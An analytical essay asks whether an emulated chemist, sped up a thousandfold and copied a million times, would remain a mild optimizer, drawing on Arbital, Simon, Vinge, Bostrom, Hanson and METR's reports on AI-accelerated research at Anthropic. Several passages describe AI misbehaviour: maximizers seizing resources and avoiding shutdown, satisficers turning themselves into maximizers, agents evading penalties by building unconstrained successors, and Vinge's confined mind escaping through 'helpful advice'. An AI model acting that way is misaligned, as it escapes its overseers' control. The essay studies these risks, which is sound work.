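# Would a human scientist remain a mild optimizer if sped up or copied many times?

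## The thought experiment and the terms it uses

Mild optimization is a term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. A mild optimizer achieves its goal well enough and then stops. It does not search extreme options for further gains or create something else that does. Human researchers seem to fit this description, since they solve very hard problems without trying to take over banks or governments to solve them slightly better. If they do fit, they are a working example for anyone who hopes to have powerful AI systems do science safely. But human researchers are also slow, tired and mortal, and there is only one of each, so their restraint may come from these limits rather than from good sense.

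A thought experiment separates these two explanations by keeping a researcher's mind as it is and removing the limits. Suppose she is a chemist, competent but not a genius, and decent in the ordinary way. She reports her failed runs, keeps her promises and would be appalled at hurting someone for a result. She is looking for a catalyst that makes ammonia at a lower temperature than existing plants need, and she has agreed with her funder on what performance would count as success. Then someone scans her brain and runs it as an emulation, a working software copy of a particular person's brain, with that person's memories and character. Her circumstances now differ in four ways.

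1. She runs a thousand times faster. The speed-up factor is the number of subjective years that a running mind lives through per calendar year, where subjective time is time as that mind experiences it. At a factor of 1,000, one calendar day gives her about two years and nine months, and a forty-year career takes roughly two weeks.
2. She exists in a million copies, which share every memory up to the moment of copying and diverge from there. Together they live through a billion subjective years per calendar year. Copying also makes room for selection among copies: someone, possibly the chemist herself, can keep, use or re-copy some copies or their results and discard the rest, according to a score.
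3. She never tires. Her thirtieth hour at a problem is as good as her first.
4. She never dies. No retirement date forces her to wrap up, and she can start projects that pay off after ten thousand subjective years.

The chemist begins the run as an ordinary good chemist, with her intelligence, knowledge and values unchanged. With so much time, she will learn things and may come to care about different things. Gradual change in what a person or group cares about, through experience, argument or selection, is called value drift. The scenario can't rule it out by stipulation because it is one of the experiment's possible results. If the scenario also made her far cleverer and she then did something monstrous, we couldn't tell whether the missing limits or her greater intelligence had caused it. Changing her character would cause a similar problem, since a million copies of a would-be dictator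 would be dangerous for reasons unrelated to research.

### Painting one car pink

To call optimization mild or strong, we need a way to quantify it. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process narrows possible outcomes toward those that score high on some measure, and it can be expressed in bits. Suppose the chemist draws N candidate catalysts independently from the same pool, tests them all and keeps the best. Only about one draw in N would match that catalyst, so her choice applies about log₂ N bits of pressure. Testing a thousand candidates applies about 10 bits, and testing a million applies about 20.

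How much pressure an agent applies depends on its rule for deciding. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with the deliberately small job of painting one car pink. The aim is an agent that paints a car and stops, but the fear is that it would fill the galaxies with pink cars instead.

The feared agent is a maximizer, an agent that always takes the option it rates highest, however small the gain. An obvious remedy is to give it a goal that it can complete. Let the outcome be worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. This fails, because the agent does not get to pick outcomes. It picks actions whose outcomes are uncertain, and it ranks them by expected utility, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. For a 0-or-1 goal that average is just the probability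 of success:

E[U] = 1 × P(at least one pink car) + 0 × P(no pink car) = P(at least one pink car)

A plan with a 0.9999 probability of success therefore beats a plan with 0.999. If each car the agent paints has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to be pink, because of a mislabelled tin or a bad primer, then painting one car gives a 0.999 probability of at least one pink car. Two cars give 0.999999, and n cars give 1 − 0.001ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. When painting more cars is no longer the best way to raise the probability, the agent can run inspections and post guards. More generally, according to Arbital, a maximizer will use all the energy it can reach if for every plan there is a better-ranked one that uses a tiny bit more energy. Much of what it then acquires has no particular connection with paint. Resources, influence and not being switched off are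 useful for almost any further aim, and the literature calls these instrumental goals.

A second example, from Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, shows that limiting an optimizer's goal doesn't by itself limit its effort. The enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* has to fill one cauldron by one o'clock, and 90 percent full already earns the top score. The workshop still floods. The broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty, so its probability that the cauldron is full enough stays below 1. Each extra bucket raises that probability slightly, and the broomstick's decision rule has no limit that would make it stop.

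The bound therefore has to be part of the agent's decision rule. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above a set threshold. If the threshold is a 0.95 probability of a pink car, the satisficer may paint one car and stop, since it has no reason to continue. But the rule also allows a plan that converts a continent into car factories to reach a probability of 0.99999999. Building a maximizer to paint the car would clear the threshold too, and Arbital's entry suggests that a satisficer able to rewrite itself would probably find "become a maximizer" an acceptable solution. A satisficer lacks reflective stability, which means that an agent would not choose to change how it decides or to build a successor that decides differently.

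Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does somewhat better. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the options that an ordinary, trusted source would produce. If a customer asks for a pink car and q is 1 percent, the quantilizer ranks everything ordinary body shops might do by how likely it is to result in a pink car, then picks at random from the best 1 percent. Body shops almost never produce galaxy-sized paint schemes, so the quantilizer almost never picks one, and this puts a bound on the harm it can be expected to do. Choosing from the top 1 percent applies log₂ 100 bits of selection, a little under seven. Arbital also says the quantilizer makes some progress on reflective stability, because it is not indifferent between staying as it is and turning itself into a maximizer or building a more powerful optimizer.

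Mildness is different from low impact, which means having few side effects. An agent told to paint the car while disturbing as little else as possible could still go to extremes, searching for strange ways to eliminate the last trace of disturbance. A mild optimizer would stop once the side effects were reasonably low.

The chemist's agreed performance target is therefore little evidence that she is a mild optimizer. The target is part of her goal, and even a maximizer with a modest goal can flood a building. If she is mild, it is because of how she decides. She repeats the decisive measurement a sensible number of times, accepts the doubt that remains and writes the paper. Mildness also limits what she can delegate. Arbital's entry on mild optimization notes that even a human, if advanced enough, at some point "gets lazy" and builds an AI to do the work, because that is easier and takes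 only a limited effort. The entry's idea of mildness is meant to exclude this, so a researcher who puts in little effort herself is no longer a mild optimizer if she hands her problem to a machine that optimizes without limit.

### Where the scenario comes from

The idea of running a human mind on fast hardware is older than the terms this report uses to discuss it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) used it to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home, with only a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of subjective time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set her free. Five of those years would take less than three minutes for the masters. Vinge reasonably assumed that a prisoner would want to get out,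 but this leaves open what a fast mind would do if nobody had confined it.

Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?", expecting the answer no. The sped-up chemist is superhuman only in the weak sense. Vinge thought the strong sense was the better guide to the future. He guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of subjective years at a million-fold speed.

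*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarizes three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The chemist's first change is in speed and her second is in numbers, with no increase in quality. A million copies of her would not automatically be a collective superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition, as the EA Forum gives it, requires performance that vastly exceeds any current cognitive system across many very general domains, and today's scientific community is already a large system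 of intellects.

Bostrom considers speeds well above a thousand times human speed. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), he says that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is sound, since a four-hour afternoon at the lower speed is equivalent to about four and a half years, and an eight-hour day at the higher speed to a little over nine hundred.

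Two of Bostrom's other points complicate the separation of speed from quality. First, digital minds are easy to edit as well as copy, so whoever runs the chemist could in principle improve her, and the thought experiment has to rule this out. Second, he held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. The three forms differ in "direct reach", what they can do themselves, but share the same "indirect reach", what they can do through things they build. A sufficiently fast chemist could, for example, take up AI research. The rule that she gets no added intelligence applies to the start of the run and doesn't restrict how she uses her time.

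The fullest source on a whole society of such minds is *The Age of Em* (2016) by the economist Robin Hanson, who calls them "ems". His proposal to train one em for a job and then copy it a million times is close to the chemist's case. An em keeps the mental habits of its original. In the chapter *Variations*, the first ems run near ordinary human speed, but most move early on to a common speed of roughly a thousand times that (between 250 and 4,000). The cost of hardware rises roughly in proportion to speed, so one em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand ems at normal speed. Hanson's ems don't suffer exhaustion or unexpected death, but they also don't have the endless life that the thought experiment assumes. He expects minds to grow inflexible with experience and retire after a few subjective centuries, and most of his ems are temporary copies that end when a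 short task is done.

The version now most widely circulated comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances of one AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A footnote explains this speed: AI systems of the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. The instances can work separately or together, and they need not be identical, because some groups may have extra training for particular tasks. Amodei adds that the physical world's response time may limit them.

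The figure of 50 million came later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where Amodei repeats the earlier definition and then asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. The essay is imprecise about speed. The definition says 10 to 100 times human speed, but the passage about the 50 million mentions AI systems operating "hundreds of times faster than humans" and, in the same sentence, gives the country ten cognitive actions for every human one. At ten to one, 50 million geniuses live through 500 million subjective years per calendar year, about half the chemist's total. At a hundred to one, they live through five times her total.

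The two scenarios thus involve comparable amounts of thinking, but they differ in who does it. Amodei's geniuses are cleverer than any human, and he allows that their motives could range from complete obedience to something alien. His account of the risks starts from that possibility. The thought experiment roughly keeps his speeds and numbers but fills the datacenter with copies of one decent person whose abilities are known.

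For now, a human scientist can be sped up or copied only in a thought experiment. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain, but no method that records every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research organization where one of the report's co-authors is an investigator, wrote in May 2026 that full emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish brains could be three to eight years away, and a human one likely a few decades.

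The chemist's fixed values depend on a distinction the same report draws between simulation and emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches the original's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it does so by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can write in the diarist's style and express her opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that there is none. An imitation model is a system that learns to produce what a human would produce, without being a copy of the human's brain. A faithful emulation of the chemist starts with her values, but someone would have to establish that an imitation model of her has them.

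### The argument under test

The worry about the chemist takes the form of an argument with three premises.

1. Human research is safe because human researchers are mild optimizers.
2. Their mildness depends on human limits: they are slow, each exists once, they tire and they die.
3. The scenario removes those limits.

If all three are true, the chemist's mildness goes when her limits go, and the reason for thinking her research safe goes with it.

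The second premise could be a claim about the chemist herself or about the system she is part of. On the first reading, if she had a thousand years to spend on a catalyst that already meets its target, she would start to care about small further improvements, then about getting the funding and laboratories they require, and she would gradually come to decide more like a maximizer. On the second reading, each copy would stay as sensible as she ever was, but using a score to choose among the results of a million copies would still optimize harder than any single chemist could. Evidence about her character bears directly on the first claim but may have little bearing on the second. The premise also combines four limits that may not all have the same effect. For example, mortality might keep her ambitions modest while speed makes no difference to them, or the reverse.

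## In what sense a human researcher is a mild optimizer

The chemist has a catalyst that meets her target. After measuring it four times, she stops looking for a better one and writes the paper. At least five different things could explain why she stops. The differences between them matter because the thought experiment would, roughly, let her do much more thinking in the same time, and that would remove some of these explanations but not others.

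One reason a researcher stops searching is that each further candidate takes an afternoon of reading and calculation, and eventually the improvement she can expect isn't worth the time. A crystallographer refining a protein structure stops when another week of work would move the atoms in his model by less than anyone cares about. If that work took ten minutes, he would probably carry on. Mildness of this kind therefore weakens as thinking takes less time and effort.

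She may also have a capped aim. If she wanted a catalyst that works at the agreed temperature and now has one, a slightly better one doesn't interest her. Similarly, a mathematician who has checked a proof, and has had two colleagues check it, usually moves on to another problem rather than spending the next year raising her confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Making checking easier gives her no new reason to want more of it, so this kind of mildness survives when thinking takes less time and effort, as long as the cap stays where it is.

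Her other values also restrain her. She would like a better catalyst, but she also wants to have dinner with her family, and she would not poison a river to get the catalyst. Dinner restrains her because it competes with the catalyst for time, so little conflict is left once she can do an evening's work in fifteen seconds. Her refusal to poison a river doesn't depend on time. Similarly, a virologist who could settle a question by infecting people without their consent doesn't do it. Thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't make the experiment more acceptable to him, though it might give him more time to find a clever argument for an exception.

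Some researchers stop only because they can't do more. This isn't mild optimization, since a maximizer with the same limits would get no further. For example, a number theorist would gladly check all fifty million cases of a conjecture by hand, but at a minute per case this would take ninety-five years without sleep, so he checks a few hundred and guesses at the rest. At a thousand times the speed, the full check would take five weeks, and he would no longer have a reason to stop early.

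Finally, other people might stop her. A clinical researcher who would like to double a dose to get a clearer result keeps to the protocol because the ethics board would otherwise close the trial. The board would have the same authority over him if thinking took him less time, but it would be less able to follow what he was doing. If the board met monthly, a researcher running a thousand times faster would experience about eighty-three years between meetings.

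Ordinary researchers have all five restraints, so we learn little about which one matters most by watching them work. A capped aim and a firm prohibition are part of how a person decides, and they fit the definition of a mild optimizer well. Inability and outside restraint are facts about the person's circumstances. Cost is harder to classify, because someone who stops because of it may be a maximizer whose calculations happen to favour stopping. In a simple case, we can work out how much those calculations change when thinking takes fewer resources.

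### When searching costs something

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a post about making AI systems less extreme, discusses *mild optimization* as a by-product of thinking that uses up resources. An embedded agent is one whose thinking is a physical process in the same world that it acts on. Its thinking uses up time, energy and computing power, which the agent may care about.

The post's example is a machine that sells tickets. Each ticket costs c and carries a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The player can buy as many as she likes, and when she stops she cashes in only her best one. Suppose her best ticket so far is worth x. Another ticket helps only if its number y is above x, and then it helps by y − x. Averaging over all the tickets she might get gives

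expected gain from one more ticket = ∫ₓ¹ (y − x) dy = (1 − x)² / 2

She should buy another ticket if this gain is larger than c. The best rule is therefore to stop at the first ticket above

x* = 1 − √(2c)

She needs to look only one ticket ahead. She keeps her best ticket, so x never falls, which means the gain from another ticket never rises. So if one more isn't worth buying now, it won't be later either.

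With c = 0.02 the threshold is 0.8. One ticket in five beats that, so she examines five on average, for a total search cost of 0.1. If thinking takes a thousandth of the resources, c falls to 0.00002, the threshold rises to about 0.994, and she examines about 158 tickets on average. She is much pickier, but her total search cost falls to about 0.003, because the number of tickets she examines grows only with the square root of the reduction in c. Her optimization pressure rises from about 2.3 bits to 7.3, an increase of five bits, whereas a search a thousand times longer would have added about ten.

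So the player stops even though, as the post stresses, she is maximizing her expected payoff the whole time. She would keep going forever only if tickets were free, because then she would settle for nothing less than exactly 1. The post adds that if an agent's payoff falls as it uses computing power, it may do best to switch itself off once it has checked its answers and further work would lower its payoff more than raise it. Arbital's broomstick floods the workshop because adding more buckets uses up nothing it cares about.

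This result is less reassuring without the ceiling at 1. In many research problems the best options are very rare and far better than the rest. Suppose instead that the values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that high values get rarer but have no upper limit. The expected gain from one more draw is then e^(−x), the threshold is ln(1/c), and the search takes 1/c draws on average. When each draw takes c = 0.02 off her final value, the threshold is 3.9 and she makes 50 draws on average. When c is a thousand times smaller, she stops at 10.8, after 50,000 draws on average. The search takes the same total off her final value on average, because she uses the whole reduction in c to make more draws.

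Whether speeding up the chemist lowers c also depends on what she minds about searching. If she minds how much calendar time a search takes, running her faster lowers c. If she minds spending hours of her own life on tedious calculations, c stays the same, because the hours feel as long as before. The post cites experiments in which people trade mental effort against physical pain, which suggests that at least part of what humans mind about thinking is how it feels.

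### Whether good enough stays good enough

A satisficer who accepts any ticket above 0.8 examines five on average, whatever they cost, because she doesn't do the player's calculation. If thinking takes less time or effort, she stays exactly as mild as before, provided that her threshold doesn't change.

The idea that people choose like this goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon wanted to replace "economic man", who ranks every option and takes the top one, with a chooser who has only the information and computing power of a real organism. Such a chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. For example, someone selling a house might accept any offer above $15,000, and a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without looking for another. Simon tried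 this method on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and found that he needed to examine fewer than a hundred.

Two parts of Simon's account give reason to doubt that people would still satisfice if thinking took much less time and effort. He thought people satisfice because they lack the knowledge and computing power to do better, which is close to the premise that human mildness depends on human limits. He also expected a person's threshold, which he called the aspiration level, to rise when she finds satisfactory options easily and fall when she finds them with difficulty.

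Simon didn't say how far the threshold rises. Suppose the chemist raises hers until finding a satisfactory option takes as much effort as it used to. If examining each ticket takes a thousandth of the effort it did before, she can examine 5,000 tickets for the original total of 0.1, so her threshold settles at 0.9998. She then searches much more than the player who weighs effort against gain.

| How she decides when to stop | Cost per option | Threshold | Average options examined | Average total cost |
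|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs cost against gain | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Weighs cost against gain | 0.00002 | 0.994 | 158 | 0.003 |
| Keeps a fixed threshold | 0.00002 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| Raises the threshold until the search is as much work as before | 0.00002 | 0.9998 | 5,000 | 0.1 |

Strangely, the maximizer who counts costs ends up milder than the satisficer whose standard for "good enough" keeps rising. This assumes that aspiration rises enough to absorb all of the savings, and people may not work like that. Simon described a different adjustment, in which an organism that easily finds satisfactory options starts to consider fewer of them. A chemist like that would find her catalyst quickly and stop searching. Simon also thought people probably don't adjust upward and downward in the same way. But he offered all this as a "vague principle" drawn from common experience, with no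 measurements, so we can conclude from it that thresholds can move, but not how much.

Referees and funders often set the threshold for what counts as good enough in research, and they know what the available methods can do. If calculations become easy for everyone, a chemist who is content with 0.8 may find that no journal will accept it.

### Mathematicians who no longer had to prove themselves

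Nobody has made a researcher think a thousand times faster, but some researchers have been freed from other constraints. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) examines what mathematicians did after winning the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in their subject, which is awarded every four years to two to four people under forty. The prize money is only about $15,000, but a medalist can expect job offers, research funding and a reputation that later failures will hardly damage.

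Borjas and Doran compared the medalists with mathematicians who were just as good but didn't win. Comparing them with their younger selves would have been misleading, since people's output changes with age and prizes tend to go to people at a high point. To find the contenders, they began with 86 winners of six other major prizes and kept the 43 whose early work drew the most citations per year. Luck played a large part in separating these contenders from the 47 medalists in the study. Oded Schramm, for example, missed the age limit for 2002 by about three weeks, and according to his obituary in the *New York Times* he would almost certainly have won otherwise.

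Until the medal year, or the last year in which a contender could have won, both groups published three to four papers a year. Afterwards the medalists published about 1.4 fewer papers a year than the contenders in the simplest version of the analysis, and 24 percent fewer in another. The medalists also moved into new fields more often. The American Mathematical Society assigns every paper to one of 73 fields, and Borjas and Doran counted a field as unfamiliar if it was neither one of a mathematician's two main early fields nor one of the fifteen closest to either. Both groups started with about 5 percent of their papers in unfamiliar fields, and the share rose to 10 percent for the contenders and 25 percent for the medalists. Since a paper in a new field took roughly 0.2 years longer to prepare, Borjas and Doran estimate that these moves explain about half of the lost output.

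One of the medalists, Stephen Smale, switched from many-dimensional topology to oscillators, a topic physicists finish early in their training. A young physicist thought the switch was absurd. Smale's work on oscillators became the mathematical foundation of chaos theory.

After winning the medal, these mathematicians produced less and tried other things. If they had been trying to maximize their output of theorems, and only the need to build a career had held them back, the medal should have let them produce more. They seem to have had several interests all along and put some of them off, which is mildness of the competing-values kind. This also counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which a researcher uses any slack to push the same measure further.

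This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The medal gave its winners security, but it didn't make thinking any easier, and the invitations that follow may even have left them less time for it. Borjas and Doran could count papers, but these may not be what the medalists cared about. Someone who spent ten years on one enormous problem would show up in the data as a decline. The medalists' chance of having a year among the most highly cited half percent of mathematicians also fell, by 15.6 percentage points, so major work that paper counts miss probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But Smale's new direction was ambitious, and a person who stops pursuing an old goal may be taking up a bigger one.

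Mathematics also costs unusually little to do. Borjas and Doran note that a prize in a laboratory science might bring in funding and raise the winner's output, and they mention a study by Chan and colleagues in which economists became more productive after winning the John Bates Clark Medal. A Fields Medal also gives its winner little power over other people, so we cannot learn from medalists how researchers would behave if they had such power.

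### What a mild researcher might build

The tickets and the medal both concern how hard a researcher works at a problem herself. Reflective stability is a stricter test because it also covers the processes she starts. Arbital gives the example of a capable human who fails this test by getting lazy and building an AI to do the work.

A researcher with limited patience looks for the easiest method that does the job well enough. For a hard enough problem, that method may be to build a machine that searches much harder than she ever would. Her impatience gives her no reason to reject this method and some reason to like it.

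Most of the restraints on her own work don't apply to the machine. Building it saves her effort. It is also compatible with a capped aim, since someone who wanted 0.8 would be satisfied with 0.9998. The limits of her own abilities don't restrain the machine, which can do more than she can. Other people might object if they notice in time. The remaining restraint is her values, in particular whether she objects to building such a machine.

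The ticket machine shows how easier thinking could make matters worse. Suppose that every option above 0.998 amounts to "get a powerful machine to do it", and that no option below 0.998 does. Then the more carefully someone searches for the best way to do a job, the more likely they are to delegate it. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 takes the first ticket above it, and has a one in a hundred chance of delegating. For the cost-counting player whose threshold has risen to 0.994, the chance is nearly one in three. A chemist who has raised her threshold to 0.9998 delegates every time.

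*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* makes a similar but more hopeful argument. It suggests that even a badly designed penalty on thinking makes an agent likely to settle for an ordinary option before it finds a way to escape the penalty by delegating. But the post also notes that this protection wears out. If the chance of escape is the same at every step, the agent will almost certainly escape eventually, and it will then search harder because the penalty no longer applies. With a one percent chance per project, the agent has a 63 percent chance of delegating at least once in a hundred projects. A commenter on the post raised the simpler problem that an agent that wants its own thinking to be efficient may build a copy of itself without that constraint, because it never cared whether its successors think efficiently.

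It isn't obvious where building an optimizer begins. Arbital's example of a minor case is a thermostat, which forces one part of the world to a particular temperature. A chemist's script that scores ten million simulated compounds and returns the best applies about 23 bits of selection, but it is harmless because every option is a compound. A script that searched over plans would be dangerous if some of the plans involved doing things to people or computers that stand in the way. There may be many small steps between the chemist's script and a system like that, each a reasonable way to save effort.

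Arbital allows one exception, that building a machine as mild as oneself might still count as mild. This would be a good rule for the chemist, but no such machine is available to her because nobody yet knows how to specify mildness so that it stays in place. The entry therefore treats specifying it as an open problem.

An obvious reply is that a decent person who saw the danger wouldn't build the machine. The chemist objects to hurting someone through a machine as much as with her own hands. On this view, the lazy genius has flawed values, and the argument doesn't apply to people without that flaw. The reply is good as far as it goes, and it improves on the ticket calculation by recognizing that refusals on principle aren't independent draws. Someone who turned down a dangerous machine for her ninety-ninth project will probably turn it down for her hundredth for the same reason.

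But the reply assumes that she recognizes the danger before she has built most of the machine, and that she cares more about the danger than about the result. She must also believe that refusing makes a difference. If she expects a rival to build the same machine next month, she may conclude that the world is better off if the more careful person builds it first.

### Developers who use AI to build AI

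AI companies are the closest thing to a real case, because they employ people who know the arguments about dangerous optimizers and are handing part of the work of building stronger AI to AI. Anthropic published an essay about this in June 2026, from which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code. Human review has become the bottleneck.

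Anthropic has since started to publish an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy with no human in the loop. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, and it did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. Anthropic also reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

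METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants.

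The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Employees' estimates in informal polls were far higher, at around twelve times their normal productivity, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence.

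Even with a wide margin of error, this supports part of the argument about delegation. People do quickly hand the building of stronger AI to AI once that is the easier way. But "lazy" is the wrong word for them, because they didn't finish early when their work became easier. They seem to have put the effort they saved into faster progress, much as Simon's rising aspiration level would predict, although competition between companies would produce the same behaviour in people whose own aspirations hadn't changed. The figures also show only that developers are building more capable systems with less human work, not that those systems are maximizers.

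The record offers mixed support at best for the reply that people who foresee the danger would refrain. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that he did so while METR was inside the company finding that its work had sped up. Anthropic's stated reason for carrying on is its rivals. According to The Next Web, it argued in its June essay that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and it proposed a system under which several laboratories in several countries could slow down together and verify that the others had done so. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028.

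Foresight has also been less reliable than the reply requires. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold the company had set for itself. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the people who watch AI R&D most closely can misjudge how fast it is going, a chemist absorbed in her catalyst may well misjudge it too.

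Anthropic shows some restraint. An automatic monitor checks every action by an agent on its platform before the action goes through, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the missing details would help others go faster. But safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development in a sample week in July, which suggests that the company adds precautions to what it builds but seldom decides against building something out of caution.

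These companies are a poor sample of humanity, because people who foresee the danger and refuse to take part mostly don't work there. The companies also face competition, and the chemist doesn't. If she is the only one looking for the catalyst and she refuses to build the machine, nobody builds it, but if there were a million copies of her, only one would have to decide differently for it to be built.

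## Running one researcher faster

Speed is the easiest of the four changes to examine alone, because there is still only one chemist and nobody is choosing among her results. Running her a thousand times faster increases how much she thinks per calendar year. We need a separate argument to determine whether it also changes what kind of researcher she is, and so whether she stays a mild optimizer.

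Speed probably does nothing directly to the chemist's character. What a faithful emulation thinks next depends on its present state and its inputs, not on how long the computer takes to run each step. If the same messages reached her at the same points in her train of thought, she would make the same decisions at either speed, just as a correspondence chess game has the same moves when replayed in a minute. Speed can change her only indirectly. It may make it easier to keep searching and so raise her standards, and it lets her live through more years before any given date. Its most immediate effect is that everything outside her seems to slow down by a factor of a thousand.

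Speed alone makes someone superhuman only in Vinge's weak sense, but it is easy to confuse the effects of speed with those of other enhancements. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whose brain to emulate first, assumes that an emulation will have the original's memories, personality and "internal value system". It then calls superintelligence inevitable, because the emulation will have perfect memory, probably internet access, and the ability to process in a fraction of a second what takes a person hours. Perfect memory, however, is a separate enhancement from speed.

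### The slow parts of a project

A researcher's work includes waiting for reactions to finish, for deliveries and for other people, and she can't hurry any of this by thinking faster. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computers with many processors, gives the effect on the whole project. Let w be the share of the original time that goes on waiting, and let s be the speed-up of everything else. The project then takes w + (1 − w)/s of its original time, so the overall speed-up is

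S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If a tenth of the chemist's time is spent waiting and her thinking speeds up a thousandfold, S = 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. A project that originally took her ten years, one waiting and nine thinking, would now take a year of waiting and a little over three days of thinking. Speeding up her thinking a millionfold instead would save only about three more days.

The speedup depends heavily on w. If half the project is waiting, it goes only twice as fast. If a hundredth is waiting, it goes 91 times as fast, and a mathematician who needs only her own thoughts works the full thousand times as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on designing computer hardware with AI, gives a hypothetical example in which a tool speeds up a fifth of the work by a factor of 20, but the whole job goes only 1.235 times as fast.

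Amdahl's law limits how soon the chemist can finish one project, but she can still get more done by running several at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI agents, mentions the usual counterpoint that extra capacity can go into doing more work in the same time (Gustafson's law). The chemist lives through a thousand subjective years during her year of waiting, and each project needs only nine years of thought, so she could keep about 110 projects going at once if someone had the laboratories to run 110 sets of experiments.

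If she sticks to one project, the share of her subjective time that she spends waiting rises from 10 percent to 99 percent.

### What pure thinking time buys

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern asks what extra time to think would be worth by itself. The chamber, from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings, so the people in it live 365 times faster than everyone else.

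Gwern finds surprisingly few research uses for the chamber. A researcher inside can't send an email or order a part, and if his hard drive fails, he needs to have brought a spare. He can't run a drug trial on patients outside. Even combining the results of published trials is hard, because papers often leave out numbers that he would have to ask the authors for. Nobody can warn him that his approach won't work or that he is reinventing a standard result from another field. He also comes out a year older, so he has only moved a year of his life to an earlier date. The chamber suits work that is urgent and self-contained, such as clearing a backlog of software bugs or analysing the stock market before a competitor does.

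Gwern then argues that most of these drawbacks don't apply to an emulation. It can stay connected to the internet, which may seem painfully slow to a mind running at 365 times normal speed but is much better than no contact for a year. It can rely on the outside world's power plants and chip factories. It doesn't age, so it could earn a dozen doctorates without using up its best decades, and it can change itself in ways ordinary people can't. While it waits for one thing, it can work on another, and if it has nothing to do, it can slow to real time. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of speed are picturing someone locked in the chamber.

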